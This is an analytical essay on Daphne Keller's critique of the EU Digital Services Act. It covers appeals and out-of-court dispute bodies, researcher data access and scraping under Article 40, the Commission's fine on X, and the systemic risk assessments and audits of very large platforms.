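# Daphne Keller on the EU Digital Services Act and its effects outside Europe

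## What the Digital Services Act requires and what Keller praises in it

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the European Union's main law on the duties of online intermediaries, the companies that carry, store or display what other people post. The EU adopted it in 2022, and it has applied in full since February 2024. It covers social networks, marketplaces, search engines and web hosts that serve users in the EU, wherever the company is based. Some lawmakers outside Europe treat it as a model, while officials in the Trump administration call it censorship.

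Daphne Keller, an American lawyer, has commented on the Act since its first draft. She was associate general counsel at Google until 2015, primarily responsible for its search products, according to Stanford Law School's biographical page, *Daphne Keller*. She now directs work on platform regulation at Stanford, where she mainly studies users' free expression when state and private power meet. In a note at the end of *The DSA's Industrial Model for Content Moderation* (2022), she disclosed that she was consulting for companies including Pinterest, which she expected to fall into the Act's most heavily regulated tier. That interest is relevant to what she writes about compliance costs. It is less relevant to her case for giving researchers access to data, because companies like the ones she has worked for must provide that access.

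### How the Act works

Under the Act, a company that hosts users' posts is not liable for an illegal post until it learns that the post is illegal, and it stays protected if it then removes the post promptly. This rule dates from an EU directive of 2000, and *Cards on the table* (2026), an explainer from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, points out that the Act kept it. The protection is narrower than that of Section 230, the US statute that largely shields American platforms from liability for what users post. Other laws, mostly national ones, determine which posts are illegal.

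On top of the immunity come duties that grow with a company's size. Some bind every host, down to a hobbyist's forum. More apply once a platform passes a threshold of roughly fifty employees and €10 million. The heaviest fall on very large online platforms (VLOPs), those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and on search engines of the same size. Ten articles matter most for Keller's arguments:

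| Article | Who must comply | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | All intermediaries | Publish clear terms of service and enforce them with regard for users' rights |
| 16 | All hosts | Let anyone report illegal content |
| 17 | All hosts | Send the affected user a statement of reasons for each restriction |
| 20 | Platforms above the threshold | Offer a free internal appeal |
| 21 | Platforms above the threshold | Take part in out-of-court dispute settlement before a certified outside body |
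| 24 | Platforms above the threshold | Send statements of reasons to a public database run by the European Commission |
| 34 | VLOPs | Assess systemic risks, such as harm to civic discourse or fundamental rights |
| 35 | VLOPs | Take reasonable measures against those risks |
| 37 | VLOPs | Pay for a yearly independent audit |
| 40 | VLOPs | Give regulators and qualified researchers access to data |

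Suppose a woman in Ghent uploads a video of a rough arrest to a large platform, and someone reports it as illegal through the form that Art. 16 requires. If the platform takes the video down, it must tell her in a statement of reasons whether it relied on the law or its own terms of service, which facts it considered, whether software made the decision, and how she can contest it. She can appeal to the platform, which must not decide the appeal by software alone. If she loses, she can go to a certified outside body. The platform pays its own costs there whatever the outcome, and hers too if she wins. The body's ruling does not bind the platform, but she can still sue in court. The platform must also send the statement of reasons, without personal data, to the Commission's database. She would have much the same rights if the platform had only lowered the video in its rankings.

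National regulators, called Digital Services Coordinators, supervise most companies. The Commission, the EU's executive, leads the supervision of VLOPs, and a board of the national coordinators advises it. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, and in extreme cases the authorities can have a service suspended across the EU.

### Why Keller approves

Keller assessed the Act in *The EU’s new Digital Services Act and the Rest of the World*, a November 2022 post on Verfassungsblog, a German-based site about constitutional law. She called the Act "a far better law than most" that other parts of the world have proposed, and she had encouraged American lawmakers to emulate much of it.

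Her main reason is that the Act mostly leaves alone what she calls "lawful but awful" speech, which is offensive or harmful but legal. Every legal system that respects human rights permits some of it. A legislature can order platforms to suppress such speech, and British lawmakers spent several years on proposals to do so. The EU instead chose to regulate how platforms write, apply and explain their own rules. Keller thinks this approach avoids the human rights problems of restricting speech that used to be legal and is easier to administer fairly. In a podcast interview, Reimagining the Internet's *Lawful But Awful and the Future of Social Media*, she said that the Act sets no new rules for speech at all. That is plainly true of the articles on notice, reasons and appeal. It is less certain for Arts. 34 and 35, under which regulators judge how platforms handle broad social harms, and she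 raised that worry in the same interview.

She also credits the drafters with leaving out fixed takedown deadlines. Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 gave large platforms 24 hours to remove manifestly unlawful posts after a complaint, and a separate EU regulation on terrorist content allows one hour after an official order. Keller calls such "turnaround time" rules problematic. Under a deadline, deletion is the safe choice for a platform that can be fined for leaving unlawful posts up but not for removing lawful ones.

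Keller's approval rests largely on what happened under the older European law. Platforms already had to remove illegal content once they knew of it, and users had little recourse when a platform made a mistake. In *For platform regulation Congress should use a European cheat sheet*, a January 2021 op-ed in The Hill, Keller wrote that platforms often took down far more than lawmakers intended where those duties were poorly defined. She added that they honored false accusations, including some from businesses that wanted to damage a rival, priests covering up child abuse, and governments that wanted proof of police violence to disappear. Clear immunity rules therefore matter for speech as well as for companies, because a platform that knows when it is liable has less reason to delete content on suspicion. Telling users why their content was removed and letting them appeal also gives people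 who are falsely accused a chance to respond.

Keller considers this a significant gain. Even at an error rate of 1%, she said in the Reimagining the Internet interview, platforms wrongly silence people millions of times a day, and those people "have a remedy now." Her figure is an off-the-cuff estimate. A right of appeal also helps only those who use it, and she has doubts about the cost of these procedures and who benefits from them. But appeals let people challenge wrongful removals, and in Keller's account, platforms' documented errors lean toward removing too much.

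Finally, Keller praises the Act for sorting companies by size and function. American bills to amend Section 230 tended to put the same duties on Facebook, a preschool's blog and a firm that supplies network infrastructure, even though an infrastructure firm often can't remove a single comment without cutting off the whole site. Keller called the European approach "about 100 times smarter" than most of those bills, though she thinks the Act still requires too much of smaller platforms. She also liked that the EU has separate laws for privacy, competition and online content, whereas members of Congress kept trying to fix all three through Section 230. Even in the op-ed, her most favorable piece on the subject, she did not propose copying everything. The draft required platforms to remove some speech that the US Constitution protects, and she doubted that court review after a removal would suit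 American law.

### Who may collect which data

In her recent writing on the Act, Keller has turned to Article 40, which drew little attention while lawmakers were negotiating it. The article gives outside researchers a legal right to data from very large online platforms, the first right of its kind according to Ohme and Seiling's *Finally, Access* (2026). Keller explains the article's two separate routes to this data in *Using the DSA to Study Platforms* (Verfassungsblog, 2025).

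Art. 40(4) gives researchers access to data that platforms hold internally, such as records of moderation decisions. Only researchers affiliated with academic institutions qualify. They apply to a national coordinator, who vets each project. The project must study systemic risks in the EU or the quality of a platform's measures against them. The Commission set out the detailed procedure in July 2025.

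Art. 40(12) deals with data that is already "publicly accessible" on a platform's site or app. Researchers outside universities, including those at nonprofits, can use it. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and take no more than the project needs. The project must concern systemic risks, but the Act does not require vetting by a regulator. Keller reads the provision as covering scraping, the automated collection of what a site shows its users, though the word does not appear in Art. 40. The Commission has taken the same view in its dealings with X and the marketplace AliExpress.

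Keller values the right to scrape publicly visible data because it lets outsiders check a platform's disclosures against its actual service. Many platforms supply data through an API, which delivers it to other people's software in a form the platform chooses. Researchers who scraped TikTok found that the supposedly representative sample in its research API was dominated by videos uploaded on Saturdays, and that the API left out the company's own videos and Taylor Swift's. Official categories can also mislead, as regulators' specifications for classifying content have at times omitted pornography and grouped hate speech with pro-terrorist speech. Researchers who scrape can define different categories, and can record rankings and page designs that an API does not convey. For Keller, this makes Art. 40(12) a backstop to every other transparency rule in the Act.

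Before the Act, a single threatening letter could end such a project. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate for millions of dollars under American contract and anti-hacking law after the nonprofit used scraped data to document hate speech on the platform. Universities sometimes refuse to approve scraping projects because of this risk.

Plenty of research still falls outside the new right to data. A study of oil companies' statements about climate change would probably not qualify. In a study that followed a slang word from 4chan through Reddit and Instagram to the news, only the Instagram part could qualify, and only if the researcher could tie it to a risk that the Act lists. Keller worries that scholars will narrow their questions to qualify.

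The meaning of "publicly accessible" is the harder legal problem, since the Act doesn't define the term. In *The Stakes of "Publicly Accessible"* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Keller argues for a broad reading. She reasons that Art. 40(8) already protects privacy and property by requiring researchers to use data only as far as is necessary and proportionate, so the definition need not exclude whole classes of data to protect them again. For example, a team studying healthcare fraud might scrape a Facebook group for cancer patients if it discards names and irrelevant posts.

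She applies the same approach to harder cases. In 2023 X briefly hid all posts from visitors who were not logged in, though anyone could still open an account. Keller thinks a platform should not be able to withdraw posts from research this way if the people who wrote them meant them to be public. For "private" Facebook groups with millions of members, she would weigh what members expected. She suggests that Art. 40 may cover posts that a platform has since deleted, because Art. 39, on advertising archives, excludes the content of ads that broke the rules and Art. 40 has no such exclusion. Posts that users deleted themselves call for more care because users have rights to erasure, but an absolute veto would let bad actors remove themselves from the record.

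Keller concedes that reasonable people may differ, and that courts might put some of this data off limits altogether. She says less about a drawback of her approach. A test that depends on each project's circumstances gives a cautious university lawyer little to rely on in advance, even though she wants Art. 40(12) to remove legal uncertainty. She sees hardly any room for doubt that terms of service cannot forbid scraping, because otherwise a platform could cancel a legal duty by what she mockingly calls the "one weird trick" of rewriting its own contract.

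### The fine on X

The Commission took the same position on December 5, 2025, when it fined X €120 million in its first decision that a company had broken the Act. The European Commission's *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025) lists three breaches. X sold "verified" blue checkmarks without meaningfully checking who was behind the accounts. Its archive of advertisements lacked required information and worked poorly. It also obstructed researchers' access to public data, in part by prohibiting scraping in its terms of service.

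X contested the data finding, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision* (2025). X said that in the first ten weeks after the Act began to apply to it, in August 2023, researchers could have paid for its commercial API or written to a general email address. It defended its later limit of one million posts a month as more generous than other platforms' quotas, and its refusal of researchers based outside the EU as a fair reading of the text. It also argued that the rules were unclear and incomplete because the Commission had not yet issued the delegated act (secondary legislation) that Art. 40(13) calls for. Keller's posts do not address this last argument, but her reading of the Act would undercut it, since she finds no power to elaborate on Art. 40(12) through a delegated act. The complaint that the rules were unclear has more support. Democracy Reporting International,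 a nonprofit with no stake in X's defense, found that platforms applied the provision inconsistently and often arbitrarily, and it also asked the Commission for guidance in *Access Granted*.

X appealed to the EU's General Court in February 2026. While the appeal was pending, it also offered changes, which the Commission accepted in July. Under the plan described in the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X will screen applications faster, provide public data for free, and stop prohibiting eligible researchers from scraping. It has until January 2027 to make these changes and must then submit to an independent audit. The board of national coordinators had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of its audit measures, but the Commission approved it after clarifying several points. By then, X had relabeled its checkmarks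 from "verified" to "premium," according to AFP's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026).

President Trump called the fine censorship, but the case is a poor example of it, because none of the three breaches involves a failure to remove a post and the data finding widens what outsiders may learn about a platform. A separate part of the investigation, on illegal content and information manipulation, comes closer to speech and was still open in July. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the US Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support X's appeal, arguing that the Commission had exceeded its authority in order to target American companies, and that the Commission said it was ready to defend the fine. If the General Court annuls the data finding, X's promise to allow scraping will lose its legal basis, and Keller's reading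 of Art. 40(12) will lose its strongest official support.

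## Keller's "industrial model" critique of notices and appeals

Keller questioned these procedures in a post on February 24, 2022, while EU negotiators were still settling the text of the Act. She described how giant platforms such as Facebook and YouTube had come to run moderation like a factory, an approach she called the industrial model. These companies break the work into standardized, documented and often automated steps so that thousands of contractors, or a piece of software, can apply the same rule in the same way. She objected that the Act makes the largest companies' methods law for companies that work differently. She supported notices and appeals, but thought the Act often went beyond protecting people's rights and required procedures that waste money.

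Keller begins with courts, which can treat disputes about speech with care because few reach a judge. Prosecutors decline cases, filing fees put people off, and judges dismiss many claims without considering the merits. Platforms, by contrast, decide billions of cases quickly and roughly. The Act requires them to keep deciding all those cases while giving each one something closer to a court's care, even if the complaint took only a few clicks to file. Keller doubts that anyone can handle so many cases that carefully.

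Keller thinks more money would not fully solve this, because people keep posting things that the rule writers did not foresee. Her examples include TikTok's "Devious Licks" videos, in which pupils showed off items they had stolen from school, and slurs that a minority has reclaimed as terms of pride. In such cases, a moderator, an appeals team and an outside body may all reach different answers, each of which may be defensible.

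Keller draws on three critics of bureaucracy. The sociologist Max Weber described a judge who works like a vending machine, taking in files and fees and ejecting judgments. Keller does not expect platforms to have such a judge. The philosopher György Lukács warned that a fully rationalized system no longer provides an understanding of the human life it governs. The political scientist James Scott used "legibility" for the standardized information through which states govern. Keller takes from his work a warning against setting detailed rules for something lawmakers barely know. She concludes that in many cases the burdens of the process will outweigh its protections.

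Unforeseen cases may not be a good reason to doubt appeals. A hurried contractor or software is most likely to misread an unfamiliar joke, so a second review is especially valuable there. Many wrong removals also involve nothing new. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body certified in Ireland under Art. 21, describes one in its *Transparency Report* (2026). Facebook had taken down a Czech photographer's artistic nude, although the nipples were blurred as Meta's rules require. The photographer complained in December 2025, the body sided with the photographer, and Meta restored the picture in March.

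Keller contrasts this with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Detailed compliance rules suit the GDPR, she argues, because it is usually clear whether a company must delete an item of personal data, so lawmakers can spell out the duty in advance. She adds that they had decades of experience with an earlier privacy directive, whereas European law before the DSA had few rules on how to moderate. She somewhat overstates the first difference, since a search engine that receives a "right to be forgotten" request must weigh privacy against the public's interest in the information, which can be as hard as any moderation decision. Her point about experience is stronger, because nobody had ever run appeals on the scale that the Act requires.

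### Appeals for a billion comments

Keller illustrates that scale with YouTube. In her November 2022 Verfassungsblog post, she wrote that the company removed roughly 9 million videos every three months and let uploaders appeal. In the same period it removed about a billion comments, for which it offered no appeal. Extending appeals to comments, which researchers have found "trivial" and "tedious" to read, would increase the number of removals open to appeal more than a hundredfold, from roughly 9 million to about a billion.

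Suppose users appeal 1% of the removed comments and a reviewer spends one minute on each appeal. That makes 10 million appeals and about 167,000 hours of work a quarter. If a full-time reviewer works 480 hours a quarter, YouTube would need about 350 reviewers.

Google could afford that. YouTube reported 6,024 moderators whose work does not depend on language, according to *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026), a study of eight platforms' disclosures for the second half of 2025. But one minute per appeal may be too little. In ODS Network's *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026), the certified dispute bodies argue that they need the rest of the thread and the video that started it to judge a reported comment. At five minutes per appeal, YouTube would need more than 1,700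 reviewers.

The expansion has probably not happened. Appeals Centre Europe reports that YouTube still regards comments as outside the Act, although the wording of Art. 17, which covers "specific items of information" that a user provides, favors Keller's reading. Trujillo and colleagues found that YouTube's report for the second half of 2025 lists only about 30 million removals and other restrictions that it imposed on user content on its own initiative for breaking its terms. At the rate Keller cited, removed comments alone would come to two billion. YouTube therefore seems to have left comments out, and the most vivid burden Keller describes is still largely a prediction.

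### The burden on smaller platforms

Keller also argues that the Act puts companies without Google's money at a competitive disadvantage. Facebook published its first transparency report in 2013, when it was worth $139 billion. It began to offer appeals for photos, videos and posts in 2018, when it was worth $374 billion and had some 35,000 employees. In the Verfassungsblog post, she wrote that newcomers take on similar duties under the Act at about fifty employees and €10 million. Part of the cost is fixed, because a company must build software for notices, appeals and reports whether it receives a hundred appeals or a million.

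The cheapest way to comply is to moderate less, for example by removing only illegal content, not using automated filters, or dropping comments altogether. Keller pointed out that most users and advertisers want more moderation than the law requires, as do many of the politicians who passed the Act, though less moderation might please people who worry about censorship. She feared a market made up of today's giants, a few tiny sites and some mid-sized sites with little moderation, leaving little room for other approaches, such as Reddit's volunteer moderators, Wikipedia's crowd of editors or Mastodon's network of independent servers.

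Keller addresses the objection that a company that can't afford fair procedures shouldn't be moderating content. She accepts this argument where lawmakers know what result they want and can prescribe it, as with privacy. But with speech, she thinks people benefit from having many platforms with different rules, and they lose that choice if the smaller ones close.

The Act exempts firms below the threshold from most of these duties, though not from the statements of reasons, and gives a firm that outgrows the exemption 12 months to prepare. Supporters can cite this in the Act's defense, but the exemption does not cover a company of 60 or 200 people, the kind of challenger Keller has in mind.

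There is little evidence of actual harm. *The Rise of the Compliant Speech Platform* (Keller 2024) quotes a moderator at a smaller platform who complains that her team spends too much time on work "that is not keeping anybody safe." Another says that the new procedures leave little room to try out ideas. Keller also expects the vendors who sell compliance services to make platforms more alike. The two anonymous complaints are a reason to look further, but they do not show that the Act has driven any company out of business or kept one from starting. Out-of-court disputes have so far mainly concerned the largest platforms, and Appeals Centre Europe accepts cases about only six services, all of them well known. Better evidence may come from the Commission, which must evaluate the Act's effect on small and medium-sized firms by February 2027.

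### What the lawmakers accepted

Keller ended the 2022 post with a list of changes that negotiators could still make. The final text, published by the Council of the European Union, grants few of them:

| Keller's request | Final Act | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Let medium-sized firms and nonprofits seek waivers | Art. 19 exempts only micro and small firms | Rejected |
| Exempt spam broadly from the duty to give reasons | Art. 17 exempts only "deceptive high-volume commercial content" | Mostly rejected |
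| Set no fixed deadlines for internal appeals | Art. 20 requires "timely" handling and names no number of days | Accepted |
| Leave platforms free to act against repeat abusers, for example with permanent bans | Art. 23 provides for suspension for "a reasonable period" after a warning | Mostly rejected |
| Keep appeals for people whose posts come down, not for those who report posts | Arts. 20 and 21 give appeals to both | Rejected |
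| Require no individual notices when a platform changes its ranking system | Art. 17 covers demotion of specific items for being illegal or against the terms | Largely accepted |

She also suggested other ways to catch mistakes, such as having platforms recheck random samples of their removals. Appeals reveal only the errors that someone contests, and Keller noted that men and other privileged people tend to appeal more, while spammers and trolls file groundless appeals in bulk. A random sample includes people who never complain, and it gives the company an error rate to reduce. It does little for people whose posts fall outside the sample, so it would work better alongside appeals than in place of them. The Act's articles on notices and complaints do not require this sampling.

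Her other suggestion was to give expert groups information about removals and let them challenge the bad ones. The lawmakers partly adopted this idea. Under Recital 149 of the Act, platforms should handle complaints without undue delay when they come from organizations that are good at spotting unjustified moderation decisions. But such a group acts on behalf of a user who has authorized it. It gets no general view of what a platform has removed, so it can't look for patterns as Keller proposed.

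### Billions of entries without the posts

In 2022 Keller predicted that the Commission's database of statements of reasons might be costly and limited, because platforms must strip out personal data and researchers would often not know what a platform had removed. Two years later, she reported that the database held more than nine billion entries. Anyone could count how often the chat service Discord had removed speech as a "risk for public security," but nobody could read the posts. The categories were also uneven, since a platform could select gender-based violence as a ground but not violence based on sexual orientation.

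The volume has stayed enormous. In September 2026 the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* counted 3.8 billion statements from 367 active platforms over the previous 180 days. Much of this has little to do with speech. An independent dashboard of the same data, also called *DSA Transparency Database*, shows that a few marketplaces dominate the totals and that Google Shopping alone delists hundreds of millions of products a month. The raw count is therefore a poor measure of how much platforms suppress Europeans' speech.

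Trujillo and colleagues put the database to a harder test. They collected all 630 million statements that eight large social media platforms had filed for the second half of 2025 and compared them with the platforms' own transparency reports, which should describe the same decisions. For actions that platforms took on their own initiative to enforce their terms, Facebook's two totals were close, at 184 million in the database and 172 million in its report. Others were nowhere near each other:

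| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in its own report |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube (without ads) | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| X | None | 20.87 million |

X filed statements only about illegal content and labeled almost all of that content as synthetic media. It also reported that it made nearly every decision without automation and on the same day the user posted, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible.

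Keller had expected thin records, but for several platforms even the counts are unreliable, which is worse. In the database's favor, outsiders could find these discrepancies only because the Act requires two sets of disclosures, and some of the problems look fixable. Trujillo and colleagues recommend clearer definitions and automatic checks before platforms publish their reports.

The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil liberties organization, filed a related complaint about the statements YouTube sends users. It argues that the explanations contain too little detail for people to contest a decision, and that requests for more often get a late answer or no useful one. Keller would recognize the problem of producing explanations in bulk without much care, but the organization draws a different lesson from it and wants YouTube to carry out the procedure properly.

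### How often appeals succeed

The main evidence against Keller's pessimism comes from the platforms' internal appeals. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions and platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. *DSA appeals*, a tally of the largest platforms' reports, found a higher rate for the second half of 2025, when platforms fully or partly reversed 17.7 million of the 45.3 million complaints they decided. These are the companies' own numbers, and Google Search reported another 17.8 million complaints without disclosing the outcomes. The reversal rates also don't mean that a third of all moderation decisions are wrong, because people tend to appeal when they think they have a case. Still, tens of millions of corrections are hard to dismiss as waste, and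 rechecking random samples would not have produced them.

Out-of-court settlement is much smaller and works less well. Few people knew about it when Appeals Centre Europe opened in November 2024. In Tech Policy Press' *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant Is Waking Up*, one of the centre's staff recalls 23 cases on the first day. By August 2025 the centre had received nearly 10,000 disputes, of which more than 3,300 fell within its scope, according to its *Transparency Report* (2025). In the year to March 2026, which partly overlaps with that period, it received more than 24,000, of which 12,400 were eligible.

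Appeals Centre Europe sided against the platforms in 88% of the roughly 10,300 decisions it made that year, but that figure is misleading because in 7,378 of them the user won by default when the platform never supplied the disputed content. In the 2,907 cases where it reviewed the content, it overturned 59% of the platforms' decisions.

The same caution applies to User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin that found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of its concluded cases. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that in cases where platforms should have supplied restricted content, User Rights decided two thirds on the basis of missing information, nearly always for the user. Some of these researchers work for User Rights and the others for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in the system's growth. Appeals Centre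 Europe is linked to the industry through its startup grant, which came from the trust behind the Meta-funded Oversight Board, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute*.

People who lose a whole account fare worst. They brought 44% of Appeals Centre Europe's eligible disputes, more than 5,000 in all, yet platforms sent the relevant content in fewer than 150. Platforms often argue that Art. 21 does not apply because they acted on a user's "behavior" rather than on anything the user posted. The ODS Network accepts this argument for conduct such as spreading malware or running fake accounts to inflate engagement, but rejects it when a platform has suspended someone for a series of posts. It says the broad use of "behavior" has shut out thousands of cases.

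Winning may not help either, because the rulings are not binding. Eder and colleagues report that TikTok ended up handling the content as User Rights recommended in nearly 90% of cases, while Meta's platforms did so in about 13%.

Keller also worried that these bodies might issue conflicting rulings and so encourage users to shop around for a favorable one. The published totals don't show whether this has happened, because they do not compare how different bodies decide similar cases. She warned that the users might be disproportionately "far-right trolls, crackpots, and contrarians," and mostly men. Appeals Centre Europe does not break down its complainants by sex or politics, but its most visible repeat users are groups that campaign against racism and other hate speech. Three of them, from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, account for more than 1,000 of the cases in which it reviewed content.

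These groups want platforms to take posts down, and they can use the system only because lawmakers rejected Keller's advice to deny appeals to people who report posts. She valued appeals mainly as a remedy for silenced speakers, but nearly three quarters of the decisions in which Appeals Centre Europe reviewed content concern posts that a platform had left up. It overturned the platform in 63% of those cases, compared with 52% of cases about removals. These figures weaken her argument for denying appeals to people who report posts. They do not disprove her view that platforms remove too much overall, because campaigners pick their cases and the body checks only whether a platform followed its own rules.

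In a sense, the three groups are testing her idea of expert challenges, though from the opposite direction to the one she proposed. Their challenges overturned 68% of the platforms' decisions, but Appeals Centre Europe knows of only a handful of these rulings that platforms have carried out. The groups also collect the rulings as evidence of systemic risks. In March 2026, the Commission and the board of national regulators invited Appeals Centre Europe to contribute to their report on those risks.

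## Systemic risk assessments, audits and the parallel with AI regulation

Unlike an appeal, which deals with one decision about one user, Articles 34, 35 and 37 deal with the largest platforms' effects on society as a whole. Keller accepts that such companies need outside supervision, but she worries that regulators who supervise a platform's "systems" may end up influencing which lawful posts people see.

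### The yearly cycle

At least once a year, each company must identify, analyze and assess the risks that arise from the design and use of its service. Art. 34 names four groups of risk:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, which include free expression, human dignity and the rights of the child
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security
- gender-based violence and harm to public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being

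The company must consider how its recommendations, moderation and advertising contribute to each systemic risk. *Explaining systemic risk* (Rijo, 2026) describes this as a shift of scrutiny from content to the systems that distribute it.

Art. 35 requires companies to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. For example, if a company finds that its video app shows some teenagers one diet video after another, it must estimate how likely and how serious the harm is, and it might then break up such runs of videos. A yearly audit under Art. 37 checks whether the company has met its duties. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the company has a month to respond to the recommendations. It then publishes the assessment, the audit and its response, without confidential passages. The first of these reports came out in late 2024.

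### Speech as a compliance matter

Keller set out her argument in *The Rise of the Compliant Speech Platform* in October 2024, soon after firms such as Deloitte and Ernst & Young had finished the first audits. She thought much of the change was justified, because without outside scrutiny platforms "can only ever check their own homework." But the habits of compliance work troubled her. A compliance department exists to keep a company out of trouble, and doing more than the law demands is often a sensible way to do that. This extra caution costs the company some money and may benefit the public when the rules concern privacy, but it means removing lawful posts when they concern speech.

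The listed risks also conflict with one another. Keller's example is the "napalm girl" photograph of a naked, suffering child in the Vietnam War. Removing it fits a rule against child nudity and arguably protects the rights of the child, but leaving it up serves free expression and civic discourse, because the picture is historically important. Art. 34 lists all of these interests without ranking them. Regulators insist that the choice belongs to the platform, and auditors aren't supposed to make it either. One auditor told Keller that he would ask how the platform had arrived at its rule and what "data and metrics" justified it, not what the right rule was.

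A platform could therefore pass its audit with either rule, as long as it had documented the choice well. This makes the audit a poor test of moderation quality, but it also prevents an accounting firm from deciding which war photographs Europeans may see. Giving the firm that power would be worse by Keller's own standards. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* supports her on the underlying difficulty, arguing that there is no value-free way to define public security or civic discourse, or to measure how platforms affect them.

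Keller adds that companies manage what someone measures. A water utility can test for contaminants because everybody agrees that they are bad. Moderation staff told her they expected regulators to look at how fast platforms resolve complaints, since speed is easy to measure. Platforms might then favor rules that a moderator can enforce with a single click. Auditors complained that they lacked established benchmarks, yet had to vouch for their findings with the highest degree of certainty and faced liability if they were wrong. Keller expected the largest companies to cope best, partly because they can send policy specialists to Brussels to negotiate the standards.

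### Breton's letters

Her example of abuse is Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner who oversaw the Act until he resigned in September 2024. *Safeguarding Freedom of Expression in the AI Era* (Calvet-Bademunt, 2024) describes three incidents. In the summer of 2023, Breton said platforms could face shutdowns if they did not crack down on problematic content during riots, and he softened the statement after 66 civil society organizations objected. That October, during the war between Israel and Hamas, he sent Meta, TikTok, X and YouTube letters that did not clearly distinguish illegal content from disinformation, which is often legal. In August 2024, shortly before Elon Musk's live conversation with Donald Trump, he wrote to X to warn that the Commission was watching for content that might incite violence, hate and racism.

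Until then Keller had defended the Act as a law about systems. In *Regulating platform risk and design* (2024), a blog post from later that month, she wrote that Breton's conduct had "deeply shaken" her faith in that view. She also used wording from the letter to X to ask ChatGPT what a platform must do under the Act to reduce risks to civic discourse and public security. It recommended acting against "harmful content," a term that in EU debates includes legal speech, and proactive monitoring, although EU law bars governments from requiring platforms to monitor users generally. A chatbot's answer is weak evidence of what a law means, and Keller acknowledged that ChatGPT might have hallucinated or mixed up old drafts. Her better point was that people trying to comply could reach the same conclusions from sloppy summaries and politicians' exaggerated claims.

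The letters show that an official can use the language of Art. 34 to pressure platforms over lawful speech. Keller does not identify any post that a platform removed because of them, and the letter to X drew a rare public rebuke from within the Commission. But she suspects that governments will learn the wrong lesson from the backlash and make such demands in private.

### What the companies reported

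The published reports support part of her worry about measurement. In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) examined how TikTok's 2025 assessment handled "Concentrated Content," the company's term for repeated videos on one theme that may harm viewers even if each video follows the rules. TikTok placed this in a broad category called "Online Engagement Risks" and rated the category as a whole, at medium-high risk before its safeguards and medium after them. Its main safeguard is software that avoids recommending similar videos in a row, but it did not disclose how much repetition it tolerates. To support the lower rating, it cited removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Those removals are easy to count, but they don't show whether the software works, because it is meant for videos that stay up.

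Some auditors have been more demanding than the one Keller quoted. Pornhub refused to introduce site-wide age verification, arguing that it would push people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected that reasoning and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). FTI went well beyond checking whether the company had documented its process. Its judgment also bears on speech, since adults would have to pass an age check to see lawful material.

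In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting minors, which gave companies a common standard for at least one risk. Most companies now compare their own procedures with the guidelines, and Meta says it has "fully integrated" them. Keller had predicted that platforms would grow more alike, though she mainly expected vendors and auditors to cause this. The guidelines also give auditors some of the benchmarks they said they lacked.

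Most companies had treated generative AI as an emerging threat in 2025, but it appeared throughout the 2026 assessments. TikTok reported that it had labeled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year. It did not make clear how many others it had missed, so the figure is another count that is little help in judging whether the safeguard works.

### What the Commission has acted on

Six of the Commission's cases from 2026 differ widely in how close they come to lawful speech:

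| Case | Stage | Subject | Lawful speech at stake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, February | Preliminary finding | Addictive design | Indirectly |
| Temu, May | €200 million fine | Illegal products | No |
| Meta, July | Preliminary finding | Addictive design | Indirectly |
| AliExpress, July | €550 million fine | Illegal products | No |
| TikTok, November | Preliminary finding | Repeated videos on sensitive themes | Yes |
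| Meta, December | Preliminary finding | Scam advertisements | Very little |

Both fines concerned goods for sale. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu had based its 2024 assessment on general information about online retail instead of evidence about its own site. A testing organization that bought products there for the Commission found that a very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and that many baby toys contained excessive chemicals or had parts that could suffocate a child. Temu had also not properly examined how its recommendations and affiliated influencers might spread illegal products. Jahangir (2026) reported in *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* that the AliExpress fine, for failures in both assessing and mitigating similar risks, was the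 largest under the Act up to that point.

Keller's fear hardly applies to dangerous chargers, because they are not speech and a safety test provides the kind of agreed measure that she finds missing for speech.

The finding against Meta is harder to classify. On July 10, 2026, the Commission preliminarily concluded that Meta had not adequately assessed how autoplay, infinite scroll, notifications and personalized recommendations encourage compulsive use. The Commission suggested in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) that Meta turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective screen-time breaks and make its recommendations "less engagement-oriented." It had made a similar finding against TikTok in February, which TikTok called "categorically false," according to Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design'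 a Systemic Risk* (2026).

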